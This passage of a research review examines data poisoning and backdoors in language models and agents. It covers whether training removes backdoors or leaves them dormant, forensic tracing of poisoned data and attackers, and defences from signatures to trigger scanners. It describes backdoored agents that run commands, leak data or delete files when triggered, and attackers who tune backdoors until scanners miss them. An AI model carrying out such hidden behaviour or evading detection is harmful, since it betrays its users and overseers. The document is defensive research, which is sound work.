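The behaviour itself explains more, because clean training seems to remove a behaviour best when its examples directly contradict it. Safety examples show a model refusing harmful requests, and backdoors for answering such requests faded in Zhang and colleagues' experiment and under Sanderson and colleagues' clean preference training. Preference training on similar safety data had almost no effect on the command backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, presumably because none of the data concerned commands. Reinforcement learning that rewards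 only finished tasks doesn't contradict such a backdoor either. *Sleeper Agents* fits this pattern less well, since its backdoors survived adversarial training that did target bad behaviour. Perhaps the trainers' examples lacked the real trigger, or the large amount of malicious data made the backdoors unusually strong.

The training stage matters because most of the removal happens during fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning often leaves what remains. But results also vary within fine-tuning. Boisvert and colleagues' customer-service backdoor kept a success rate above 90% after clean fine-tuning, while the success rates of Zhan and colleagues' backdoors fell to between 7% and 20%. The poison rate can't explain the gap, because both studies poisoned about half of the examples used to install the backdoor. Both also gave the customer up to 5,000 clean examples. The tasks, models and training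 settings all differed, and no experiment has separated their effects.

The poisoning rate seems to affect whether pretraining poison survives post-training, especially for complicated behaviour. The gibberish attack survived with 0.001% of tokens poisoned, whereas the command backdoor had almost disappeared even at 0.01%.

Model size is the hardest factor to interpret. Zhang and colleagues found a clear effect of size only on prompt leaking, which increased in larger models. The command backdoor also grew stronger with size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. However, larger models may have learned the rule better rather than kept more of what they learned. The researchers couldn't measure how much each model had learned before fine-tuning, because the backdoor was barely visible until the models knew the chat format. Graf and colleagues could measure the slant they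 had planted both before and after fine-tuning, and the larger models lost more of it.

### Erased or only inactive

A backdoor is erased if nothing left in the model would help the behaviour return. It is inactive if the behaviour does not appear in tests but could return under other conditions or after further training. An attack success rate of zero could mean either.

The command backdoor is a clear example of an inactive backdoor. A developer who tested the model right after pretraining would have found little, but clean fine-tuning then activated the backdoor by teaching the model the chat format. The harmful-answer backdoor that Zhang and colleagues planted is a less clear example. After safety training, the trigger did not produce more harmful answers, but it often made the model produce incoherent text. The poisoning therefore still had an effect, though not one useful to the attacker.

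Testers can also misjudge what triggers a backdoor. Sumit and colleagues found that one family of teacher models responded to the trigger anywhere in a prompt, while their students responded only when it came at the end. A developer who tested it in the middle would have wrongly concluded that distillation had removed the backdoor. The researchers therefore recommend testing the trigger in several positions, along with similar strings that aren't the trigger. They subtract the average response to those strings from the response to the real trigger. One set of teachers refused 99.5% of requests with the trigger and 99.0% with a similar string, a difference of 0.5 percentage points. Those teachers had learned to react to almost any odd ending, which the success rate alone would not have shown.

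In the decontamination experiments, the researchers trained agents to name the second backdoor's trigger and then decline the harmful action. The agents still recognised the trigger every time but almost never acted on it. The researchers also looked at which words the internal activity of one model that seemed clean favoured at each layer. They found traces of the original backdoor in the middle layers, although the model's final answer was normal. They present this as an illustration, and it doesn't show that the backdoor could return.

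A more direct test would be to retrain a cleaned model and a never-poisoned one on the same small dose of the original poison, and count how many examples each needs before the behaviour appears. If the cleaned model needs fewer, the backdoor was inactive rather than removed. The closest existing evidence is Sanderson and colleagues' three-stage run, in which the backdoor did not return. However, the later dose of poison in that run was in a reward model, and poisoned examples for the model to imitate might have had a different result.

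## Whether the attacker can be identified

Investigators can start from a backdoor that survives training and try to trace the poisoned data, the route it took and the person responsible. Hershkovitz calls forensic attribution immature and costly, and lists it as a gap for future research. That is fair overall, though researchers can now find poisoned examples in small datasets quite reliably. Identifying the route and the person still depends on ordinary record-keeping and detective work.

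### Which data caused the behaviour

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, built an early tool for this step. They assume that the investigator has the model, all its training data and the input that the model got wrong, and that no more than half of the data is poisoned. The tool clears innocent data until only suspicious data is left:

1. It estimates how the model's weights would change if the model forgot each training example.
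2. It sorts the examples into two groups according to those changes. Poisoned examples tend to end up together because they affect the weights in similar ways.
3. It makes the model forget one group, by training it to treat every answer as equally likely for those examples while keeping its answers for the rest.
4. It tries the attack input again. If the model is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, the group was innocent and the tool sets it aside.
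5. It repeats the process on the remaining data until it can't clear any more.

In symbols, a group is innocent if

ℓ(F⁻(x), y) ≤ ℓ(F(x), y)

where x is the attack input, y is the wrong answer, F is the original model and F⁻ is the model after forgetting. The loss ℓ is low when the model is confident in y. In one test on small pictures, the loss started at 0.09. It fell to 0.02 when the model forgot an innocent group and rose to 6.91 when it forgot the poison. In the cookery school, the head would make the model forget the soups, see that it still mentioned penguins, and clear the soups.

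The researchers tested the tool on nine combinations of attack and dataset. In each, at least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it flagged at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. A search took between two minutes and three and a half hours on one graphics processor. In the test they examined most closely, the poisoned examples that the tool missed had hardly contributed to the attack.

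All of these models classified pictures or malware. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a similar tool for jointly trained models. Jia and colleagues found that the 2022 tool did less well when the training data was unbalanced.

Scale is a bigger obstacle. In the test on small pictures, 5,000 of 50,000 were poisoned, and the published rates imply that the tool wrongly flagged about 25 of the other 45,000, or 0.055%. At the same error rate, it would wrongly flag about 1.7 million of the 3.15 billion documents in Olmo 3's final mix, when perhaps 250 were poisoned. The error rate might well be lower there, since the tool stayed precise in attacks that used less poison. But even at a rate a thousand times lower, the tool would flag about 1,700 clean documents, still more than the number poisoned.

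### Tracing the behaviour of language models

Another family of methods scores each training example separately. An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if the developer had left out one example and trained the model again:

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is the training example, z′ is the output under investigation, and each ∇L measures how the loss on that text changes with the weights. H describes the curvature of the loss, which determines how far the weights would move. A high score suggests that training on z made z′ more likely. Computing H exactly is impractical for a large model, so researchers approximate it. Shan and colleagues found fewer than 69% of the poisoned images in a collection of small pictures this way, and abandoned the attempt on a larger collection after 15 days of computing.

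Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had much better results in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* by comparing a model's internal activity instead of its weights. For each training example, they recorded the model's internal state at the end of the prompt and the change in that state that would make the answer more likely. They then ranked the examples by their similarity to the unwanted output. In three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned with a backdoor, nearly all of the 100 highest-ranked examples were poisoned. None of the six earlier methods they tried reached 10%.

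Poisoned examples for a single backdoor usually resemble one another, which makes them easier to identify. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) introduces a harder test with 500 poisoned examples and 500 harmless ones that also contain the trigger, so a method can't pass just by finding the trigger.

Tracing a model's behavior to its pretraining data is harder still. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that showed a grammatical pattern or linked the two halves of a fact. If only the model with those sentences learned the pattern or fact, a good tracing method should rank those sentences highly. Up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences were the right kind for the easiest pattern, but at most 35% were for facts. On one of the four grammatical patterns, a keyword search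 was right every time and beat every influence method.

Removing the sentences that supported facts lowered accuracy on those facts only from 20.5% to 17.3% in the model trained on Wikipedia. The model seems to have relied partly on indirect evidence, such as how often a name appeared. This study involved no poisoning, but it suggests that a backdoor with an unusual trigger will be easier to trace than a slant towards one company, because much unpoisoned text about that company also affects the answers.

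A high influence score doesn't prove that the data caused the model's behavior. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which such scores corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed the data or changed its weight in training. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistakes could lead to "unwarranted blame". Different methods can also disagree, so someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever one supports their accusation, a risk that *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) raises. An investigator who names a culprit should therefore report the results of every method tried.

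### Tracing documents that a model looked up

When a false answer came from a retrieved document, the investigator can remove the document and ask the question again without retraining the model. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGForensics, a tool that uses this advantage. After a user reports a wrong answer, the tool fetches the documents that rank highest for the question and asks a language model whether each one led to the error. It removes the flagged documents and fetches replacements until it has a full set with none flagged.

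A later tool, RAGOrigin, relies less on a language model's classifications. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool goes down the ranked documents in batches until the batches stop producing the wrong answer. It then scores each document on two measures of its similarity to the question and on how much more likely it makes the wrong answer. On five standard collections of questions, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most about 3% of the clean documents it examined and missed almost none of the poisoned ones. On two of those collections, RAGForensics missed 79% and 87% of the poisoned documents from one type of attack because they caused its language model to misclassify them.

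These tools can also give a clue to the attacker's motive. In *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) look for influential words that recur across the retrieved documents. These words often reveal the answer the attacker wanted. But all three tools search a document store, so they can't find the source of a falsehood that the model learned in training.

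### Poison from several sources

Researchers have tested some tracing methods on poison from more than one source. Shan and colleagues planted two backdoors with different triggers but the same false label, and put both triggers in one picture. Their tool still found the poison from both, with precision and recall above 98.4%. RAGOrigin reportedly achieved high accuracy when several independent attackers poisoned the same document store.

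The most informative test for an investigator traces poison to contributors rather than to individual examples. In *UTrace*, Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) simulated ten organisations that train a model together without showing each other their data. They spread the poison over one to four of the organisations and scored each organisation by its most suspicious examples. UTrace flags an organisation only if its score is one that innocent organisations would very rarely reach.

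The table converts their results for an image classifier into the average number of culprits accused.

| Type of attack | One culprit | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible trigger, false labels | 1.00 | 1.99 | 2.97 | 3.82 |
| False labels on one kind of picture | 0.72 | 1.27 | 1.41 | 0.96 |
| Subtle changes to pictures, with a trigger | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Subtle changes, aimed at one picture | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

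With the crudest attack, UTrace caught nearly every culprit, regardless of how many there were. In the last row, it did worse as the number of culprits grew, probably because each one held less of the poison and looked less suspicious. The chance of accusing at least one culprit fell from 50% with one culprit to at most 38% with two and at most 4% with three. The last two figures are upper limits because this chance can't exceed the average number of culprits accused.

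UTrace also ranks the organisations, and in that same attack the top-ranked one was always a real culprit. With four culprits among ten organisations, a random pick would have been right 40% of the time. An investigator could therefore have used the ranking to decide whose records to examine first, even when no score was high enough for an accusation.

An older method removes one organisation's data at a time and checks whether the error disappears. Rose and colleagues show why this can fail when two organisations' data contain the same poison. If two suppliers both sent the cookery school penguin recipes, removing one supplier's recipes leaves the other's, so the error remains and both suppliers look innocent. Investigators therefore need to test groups of contributors as well as individual ones.

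In all of these tests, the researchers put the poison directly into the training data or document store. No test had poison arriving through a web page, a supplier and an insider, with separate records for each route.

### By which route it came

Graf and colleagues could trace their planted comments from web page to training set because they knew the text in advance. An investigator has to start with a suspicious document and trace it back to its source using whatever records survive.

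| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl records and page histories | The address a text came from, when the crawler copied it and sometimes which account added it | Who controls the account or the site |
| Dataset versions | The first version that contains the text | Who made the change, and whether another copy arrived separately |
| Digital signatures | That somebody with a particular key approved exactly this file | Whether the file was already poisoned, and whether the key was stolen |
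| Access logs | Which account changed a file, when and from which machine | Who was using the account |
| Account and payment records | A name, address or bank account behind a login | Whether the details are genuine, and whether the person acted for somebody else |

Comparing dataset versions is usually the best place to start. Suppose the penguin recipes are in version 12 of the school's file but not in version 11, and the school added a supplier's collection in between. The head compares the file with the supplier's original delivery. If the recipes are in the delivery, the supplier has to check its own versions the same way, and may find that it copied the recipes from a public web page. If they aren't, somebody changed the file after the delivery arrived, and the access log narrows the search to the accounts that could have changed it.

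A signature on the delivery makes that comparison much stronger, because any later change to the file would invalidate the signature. It doesn't help if the supplier signed a file that already contained penguins. Stolen credentials cause a similar problem. In the March attack on LiteLLM, the malicious versions came through the project's real publishing account, so checking the publisher's identity would not have exposed them.

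An attacker becomes harder to identify as time passes. The Wikipedia text in Olmo 3 was more than two years old when the model came out, and web hosts and employers often delete their logs sooner than that. If a backdoor is designed to stay dormant until a crisis, the dataset may be the only record left by the time it activates. The developer can prevent some of this loss by keeping old versions and logs for as long as the model is in use, but it can't make web hosts do the same.

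### Who placed it

Knowing which account was used doesn't establish who used it, and that person may have been acting for someone else. In a company, investigators can compare the access log with door records, work schedules and the employee's own computer, which helps to distinguish a dishonest employee from an intruder using a stolen password. On a public site, investigators may need a court order, possibly from another country, to get the account's details, which may be false.

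Investigators also have to consider that someone may have planted the evidence. Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker could try to make their tool point to an innocent data supplier. They want reliable provenance records and a human check of the result before anyone assigns blame. Planted evidence is a familiar problem in ordinary cyberattacks. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics had features that pointed to North Korea, but US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

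Governments can draw on evidence that companies don't have, such as intercepted messages, informants and access to the attacker's own networks. When the FBI blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, it published some technical similarities and said it was withholding other information to protect its sources. The withheld evidence may have been sound, but outsiders could not check it, and some security specialists doubted the conclusion.

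Whether and when to accuse another state is also a political decision. Britain and the United States publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya only in February 2018, nearly eight months after the attack. A government may speak early to deter another attack, wait for allies to join it, or stay silent to protect a source or a negotiation. Its silence about poisoning therefore doesn't show that it has no suspect. When it does accuse a state publicly, it may have less evidence than a prosecutor would need for a conviction.

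### Whether more routes help or hinder investigators

Hershkovitz expects an attack that combines routes to be harder to trace. That would be true if investigators needed a trace from every route, but not if one were enough. Suppose each route independently has a 20% chance of leaving a usable trace. An attacker who used three routes would have a 48.8% chance (1 − 0.8³) of leaving at least one trace and a 0.8% chance (0.2³) of leaving all three.

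More routes therefore help the investigator if one trace is enough, and help the attacker if the investigator needs all three. The quality of the records also matters:

| Chance of a trace on each route | One route used | Three routes: at least one trace | Three routes: at least two | Three routes: all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 48.8% | 10.4% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 87.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
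| 80% | 80% | 99.2% | 89.6% | 51.2% |

Suppose an investigator must trace two of an attack's three routes to identify the attacker. The extra routes then help the attacker if records are so poor that each route has less than a 50% chance of being traced, and help the investigator if the chance is higher.

In practice, traces are unlikely to be independent, since one route can lead investigators to another. Suppose that after finding any trace, investigators re-examine each remaining route and find a trace there half the time. With the original 20% chance per route, the chance of finding all three traces rises from 0.8% to 15.2%. Re-examining the routes requires cooperation from the web host, the supplier and the employer, which may be reluctant to help if one of them could be liable. Coordination between attackers also creates evidence, since an insider and an outside team must exchange instructions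 or money, and an intelligence service may intercept their messages even if the training data contains no trace.

The *UTrace* results suggest that extra routes could instead help the attacker if a fixed amount of poison is divided among them, even when one trace would have been enough. The calculation assumes that each route keeps its 20% chance however many there are, but each smaller share of poison may be harder to notice, as it was in the subtler attacks. This applies to evidence from the model and the data, but not to access logs, because an unauthorised change leaves the same log entry whether it affects one recipe or fifty.

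Known incidents give only a rough idea of which situation is typical, and none was a confirmed case of combined poisoning. A slow login led to the discovery of the xz-utils backdoor, but its author remains unidentified despite years of account activity. In the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks, Aqua Security, the LiteLLM team and PyPI each saw a different part of the operation and published what they knew, and the police later charged two people. In both cases a single trace led to the discovery, but identifying the people responsible required, or would have required, evidence from several places. Cases in which nobody combined the evidence are less likely to become public, so the record probably makes cooperation look more successful than it is.

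Hershkovitz's claim is therefore most plausible for identifying who ordered an attack, particularly if the routes cross borders and the organisations involved don't share their records. It is much less plausible for detecting the attack, because each additional route is another place where someone might notice it.

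## Which defences hold when any route may be poisoned

A developer can try to keep poison out of the training data, train the model so that a little poison doesn't matter, or test the finished model for signs of it. A customer who downloads a model can only test it and has to rely on the supplier for the other two defences.

### Guarding the entry points

The simplest control is a hash. The cookery school's supplier publishes the hash of its recipe file, and the head of the school checks that the downloaded copy has the same hash. This doesn't help if an attacker can replace both the file and the published hash. A digital signature protects against this. The supplier computes it from the file with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key, so an attacker who changes the file also has to steal the private key.

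A signature shows who released a file but doesn't show that its contents are sound. Security agencies from eight countries warn in NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* that signature checks miss any change made before publication.

Provenance records cover more of a file's history. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency, the civilian cyber-security agency CISA and their partners, recommends signing the original data and having each person who revises it sign the revision. It also recommends an append-only ledger, where people can add entries but not remove them. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the developer should stop the run and look for changes.

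An insider can still make a malicious change and sign it. Separation of duties makes this harder by dividing the rights to choose sources, edit data and start training among different people. Two-person approval requires a second person to accept each change before it takes effect. The rule works only if nobody can bypass it by writing directly to the storage system.

The reviewer can also easily miss poison in a large change. A colleague can read 50 edited recipes in an afternoon. Reading the 2.3 million fine-tuning examples for the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model, at 30 seconds each, would take more than 19,000 hours. If 250 of them were poisoned and the reviewer read a random 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one poisoned example would be about 10%. Two-person approval is therefore much better at stopping an employee's small edit than at stopping poison in a supplier's large delivery.

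Crawled web pages are the hardest to guard, because there is no approved original to check their hashes against. NSA suggests looking for consensus, for example by accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. That makes an attack harder, but it also discards rare information, and material from the Pravda network could still pass because it already appears on about 150 domains. NSA advises organisations that can't check crawled data properly not to use it until there is a way to establish trust. Few developers of general-purpose language models could follow this advice, since most of their text comes from crawls. NSA describes filtering in their case as "a best-effort endeavor".

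### How well the official guidance has aged

In early December 2026, the latest edition of NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), was still the one from March 2025, to which NIST had added only notes about corrections. The eight-country guidance dates from March 2026, according to CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*. The guidance recommends a bill of materials that lists a model's data sources and known limitations, and a register of the model versions that an organisation has tested and approved.

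It also recommends reproducible builds, in which a developer releases a model's components and instructions so that customers can build the model themselves and compare hashes. This would expose weights edited after training, because the rebuilt model wouldn't match. But a rebuild would also reproduce any poison in the training data, so the hashes would still match, and rebuilding a large model costs about as much as training it did. NIST adds that the randomness in training makes it hard to verify that a supplier ran the code it claims.

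Two pieces of the NSA's advice from May 2025 fit the evidence poorly. The first is to add clean data until it "outnumbers" the poison and the model forgets the poison. Later that year, Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed for a simple backdoor hardly changes as the dataset grows. The second is to treat gradual changes in a model's performance as a natural shift in its inputs and abrupt changes as a sign of an attack. A well-made backdoor causes neither kind of change, because performance on ordinary inputs stays the same.

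The 2026 guidance also overstates the evidence for real attacks. NCSC-NZ and its partners write that the 2025 joint guidance confirmed that adversaries are already poisoning training data. The 2025 guidance says only in general terms that malicious actors use data poisoning. It describes no incident, and its evidence on web-scale data comes from the experiments by Carlini and colleagues.

### Training that tolerates some poison

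Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a way of training whose guarantee doesn't depend on how the poison arrived:

1. A hash function assigns each training example to one of many groups. The assignment depends only on the example itself, so adding or removing one example doesn't move any other.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each group.
3. For each new input, every model votes, and the answer with the most votes wins.

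An inserted example goes into one group, so it can change at most one vote. If the winning answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the result can't change as long as the number of insertions and deletions is no more than

ρ = ⌊(n₁ − n₂) / 2⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. The rule for breaking ties can lower this limit by one.

Suppose the cookery school trains 1,000 models to judge whether a recipe is safe for people with nut allergies. For one recipe, 600 vote "safe", 340 vote "unsafe" and 60 vote "unclear". At worst, each inserted example moves one vote from "safe" to "unsafe" and narrows the gap of 260 by two, so the answer can withstand about 130 insertions. Changing an existing example counts as a deletion and an insertion, so the answer can withstand only about 65 changes.

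The guarantee is the same whether an attacker inserts all 130 examples through one employee or inserts 50 through web pages, 50 through a supplier and 30 through a labeller. Combining routes helps the attacker only if it increases the total number of poisoned examples.

The school can calculate the limit without a clean dataset because the guarantee works in both directions. If the data it used differs from the clean version by no more than ρ examples, models trained on the clean version would have produced the same verdict. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, assuming the trigger wouldn't cause errors in models trained on clean data.

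Levine and Feizi tested the method on three image datasets. The table shows how much poison the method is guaranteed to withstand for at least half of the test images.

| Collection | Pictures inserted or removed | Labels changed, pictures untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | More than 500 | More than 600 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 9 | More than 300 |
| German traffic signs | 20 | 176 |

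The last column comes from a variant for cases where only the labels are in doubt. Each model learns from all the pictures but sees only its own group's labels, so it has more data to learn from. This suits a developer who worries about dishonest labellers, but the attack by Jha and colleagues changed 1,000 labels in CIFAR-10, well beyond the guaranteed limit. An attack that exceeds the limit may still fail, but there is no guarantee that it will.

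The limit drops from 500 digits to nine photographs because photographs are harder to classify, so when the data is split, models trained on small groups of them make more mistakes and disagree more. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) raises the limits by using each example to train several models in a controlled way. But there may not be much more to gain. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a model needs n clean examples to answer correctly, a dataset of N examples can tolerate an amount of poison roughly proportional to N/n. If so, both voting methods are within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided they use the most data-efficient way of training.

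Voting has not been practical for large language models because it divides the training data among many models, and each needs a great deal of data to work well. Withstanding 250 poisoned documents requires a lead of about 500 votes, and so at least 500 models even if they all agree. Dividing Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens among 500 models gives each about 12 billion. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with about 600 million parameters, the size of the smallest model that Souly and colleagues trained. The developer would have to replace one large model with 500 small ones and run all of them for every answer. Language models also write free text, so 500 good answers might all be worded differently. The models could vote on each token instead, but many of those votes would be close.

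A developer could save money by fine-tuning 500 copies of one pretrained model on separate groups of examples. The guarantee would then cover only the fine-tuning data, because all 500 copies would inherit any backdoor in the original. It also doesn't cover an insider who edits the training code, the finished weights or the program that counts the votes. Shared filters can also break the guarantee. If one poisoned page causes a deduplication tool to discard clean pages from several groups, that page can change several votes.

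The NSA recommends using groups of distinct models because poison may affect only some of them. This reasoning holds only if the models' training data is separate, since five different models trained on the same crawl could all learn the same backdoor.

### Testing the finished model

TrojAI, the US intelligence community's research programme on backdoors, tested detectors in a series of competitions. Teams submitted software, and NIST ran it on a hidden mixture of clean and backdoored models. The main score was the chance that a detector rated a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

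In the 2024 round on large language models, the four best teams all scored 1.0, but every backdoored model in that test had to respond to each of its triggers more than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues report that scores varied widely when evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models with weaker backdoors, and in the worst case fell to roughly the level of guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors lowered the median score by less than 0.05.

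A weak backdoor may be enough for an attacker. One that works 10% of the time has an 88% chance of working at least once in 20 attempts (1 − 0.9²⁰), and it may require fewer poisoned examples. The programme's researchers ran detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. Given the results on weak backdoors, this finding is better evidence against strong backdoors than against weak ones.

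Detecting a backdoor as it activates is easier than finding its trigger in advance. The evaluators trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to recognise the internal activity that a trigger produces. The probes' median score was 0.993, but they needed training examples that contained the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes other probes that were trained without the trigger and still scored above 0.99 on models with deliberately planted backdoors. If such probes also work on unknown backdoors, a customer could monitor a model in use without first finding its trigger.

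Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for unknown triggers. It relies on three observations:

- A trigger changes the model's attention, which is the mechanism that determines which parts of the text most affect the next token. The model concentrates on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes unusually predictable.
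- Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that created the backdoor. Prompting them with the markers that normally open a conversation can make them repeat fragments of those examples.
- Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

The scanner collects text the model has memorised, picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them as possible triggers. It needs the model's weights but no further training. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, it found 36 of 41 backdoors that always produce the same response, and flagged none of 13 clean models. For backdoors that make a model write insecure code, it recovered a working trigger in most of the six models tested.

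Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still correctly clear all 13 about 5% of the time. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would be a problem for a public repository. If ten of 10,000 uploads had backdoors, the scanner would find about nine and wrongly flag about 100 clean models. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

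Later work found weaknesses in two of the ideas behind such tools. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the assumption that a backdoored model will reveal its trigger when it generates text freely. The trigger was an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter rather than a fixed phrase, and only one of 512 generated texts had anything to do with it. The test covered only one step of Microsoft's scanner and one backdoor, but it suggests that triggers based on meaning may rarely surface this way.

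Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found part of the trigger without running the model. The method scores every token in the vocabulary at several places in the weights and picks the highest score overall. Khilar fixed this rule before building the test cases, and the method identified a correct token in all 14 ordinary backdoors, in two models with fewer than 400 million parameters. It failed on eight models trained with a penalty designed to defeat it. In each of them, the trigger still ranked first in at least one place, but another token scored higher elsewhere, so the method chose that token instead. Khilar offers no fix for this.

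Khilar's result matters more for poison from suppliers and insiders than for poison from the web. A supplier, or an insider with access to the weights, can run any public scanner on a model before release and adjust the backdoor until the scanner finds nothing. Someone who plants text on a web page can't do this, because they have no access to the developer's model during training. A clean scan is therefore better evidence against poison from the web than against poison from a careful supplier.

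Scanners may also face a limit that none can overcome. NIST cites a theoretical result that backdoors cannot be distinguished from natural patterns in the data unless the defender assumes something about the attack. Every detector therefore depends on such an assumption, such as that the trigger is a fixed phrase or has an unusually strong effect, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

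### What developers disclose

Published training data, such as that of Olmo 3 and Apertus, doesn't show how many employees could have changed it or whether a second person approved any changes.

Microsoft says it offers malware scanning for prominent models on Foundry, its model-hosting platform. Such scanning would miss a backdoor in the weights. In the same announcement, Microsoft recommends securing the whole process of building a model, but it doesn't describe the controls on its own training data or say that it runs the new scanner on the models it hosts.

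Apple runs AI models for its users on a system called Private Cloud Compute. Reese and colleagues praise it as a protection against insiders because it limits each employee's access and frequently replaces the computing environment, which undoes unauthorised changes. But replacing the environment only restores the official model, including any backdoor that poisoning introduced during training.

In its official guidance, the NSA asks suppliers to certify that their data and models are free of *known* compromised data. This assurance may not mean much, because a supplier that never looked could honestly give it. The NSA also asks for evidence that the supplier's filters work, which is more useful. A customer could also ask how many people can change the training data or weights without a second approval, what share of the data arrived with a valid signature, and how often the supplier's scanner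 finds backdoors planted as a test. Publishing every detail would help attackers evade the scanner, so an independent auditor might have to check some of the answers in private.

### Checks that have to span the pipeline

| Defence | Poison already in a web page or supplier's file | Training file changed after delivery | Weights changed before release | Weights changed after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
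| Hashes and signatures | Miss it | Catch it, unless the attacker can also sign | Miss it if the developer signs the altered model | Catch it |
| Two-person approval | Mostly misses it in large deliveries | Catches it unless the reviewer is fooled or complicit | The same, if the rule covers weights | Outside the developer's control |
| Deep Partition Aggregation | Tolerates it up to a limit | Tolerates it up to a limit | No protection | No protection |
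| Trigger scanners | Sometimes catch it | Sometimes catch it | Sometimes catch it, but the attacker can test against them | The same |

None of these defences covers every column, so a developer needs several. A single team can run some of them. For example, the team that downloads pictures can check their hashes, and the team that manages labellers can compare several people's answers to the same question.

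Provenance records have to cover the whole pipeline, from the original page or delivery through every filter and training run to the released weights. They are most useful together with a scanner, because the records alone don't reveal which trigger to look for. If a scanner finds the blue-teapot trigger in the cookery school's model, the school can use a continuous record to search every source for teapots, see who approved the data and identify every other model trained on it. If each team keeps its own record, the search may stop at the first gap.

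The developer also has to test the model's behaviour at every stage, because separate tests of two poisoned datasets can both fail to detect the poisoning. The developer should repeat the tests on the exact version that customers will receive.

The last safeguard is to limit what a poisoned model can do. NIST recommends treating models as untrusted parts of a larger system, which works the same way whichever route the poison took. An agent that can't contact outside servers can't send stolen data to one directly. But Boisvert and colleagues note that a backdoor could instead make it delete files, change permissions or send the data through an approved email account. A customer would therefore need to restrict each kind of harmful action, or have a person approve it. These restrictions do little against a model that has learned to favour one company in its answers, because the customer wants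 it to write answers.
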